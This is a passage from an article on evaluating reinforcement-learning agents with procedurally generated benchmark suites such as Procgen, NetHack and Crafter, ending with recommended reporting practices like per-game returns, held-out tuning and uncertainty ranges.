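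Castro adds that researchers who design an environment to test learning agents may build in their own assumptions. Atari games avoid this problem because professional designers made them for people to enjoy. NetHack also avoids it, unlike Procgen and Crafter. However, NetHack's designers had no reason to separate memory, knowledge and planning, so a low score there is hard to interpret.

### The case for cheap, shared tests

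A suite with low construct validity can still be useful. In the early CoinRun experiments, agents that had mastered 100 training levels failed about a third of new ones. Better vision or exploration can't explain that gap, because the same trained agents played both sets of levels, and both sets came from the same generator. The suites are most convincing when used to compare one agent's performance on familiar and unfamiliar levels, and less so when used to rank different methods by a single average.

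Variety also limits how much a narrow solution can raise the average score. Procgen has 16 games, so a trick that works only in *BigFish* can raise the average by at most a sixteenth of the normalized scale, as long as scores stay below 1. A method therefore has to do reasonably well in many games to get a high average, even if each game tests something narrow.

These suites run fast enough that other researchers can repeat an experiment and sometimes correct it, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Matthews and colleagues measured the speed of the complete training process on one desktop computer with a consumer GPU. It ran at 7,638 steps per second for Procgen, 5,628 for NetHack and 1,580 for Crafter. A 25-million-step Procgen run would therefore take about 55 minutes, although a larger network would slow it down. Results from a more realistic test that only one company can afford to run would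 be harder to correct.

### What researchers should report

The evidence supports several practices, most of which cost little:

- **Returns:** Give training and test returns for every game, next to a random policy's score. An average over games can't distinguish a failure to learn *Miner* from a failure to transfer in *Heist*.
- **Tuning:** Castro recommends tuning a method on some games and comparing it with rivals on others. A Procgen researcher could tune on four games and report the other 12. Baselines need the same amount of tuning, since careful tuning took plain PPO to second place in the 2020 competition.
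- **Uncertainty:** State the number of training runs and give a range for each score. If two methods are close, say that the ranking is uncertain.
- **Settings:** List the training levels, the number of steps, how the agent picks actions during testing, and the software options. Castro found that some Atari libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and others don't, and that this can greatly change scores.
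- **Raw data:** Publish the results of every run. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) argues that missing baseline data forces researchers to repeat old experiments, often with incomplete instructions and outdated software.
- **Explanations:** Test why a method works. Jordan and colleagues surveyed 144 experimental papers from a 2022 conference and found that 91% compared performance, but only 35% included an experiment on how an algorithm works. Comparing EDE's two kinds of exploration bonus is an experiment of this type, and it supports the exploration explanation better than EDE's place in a ranking does.
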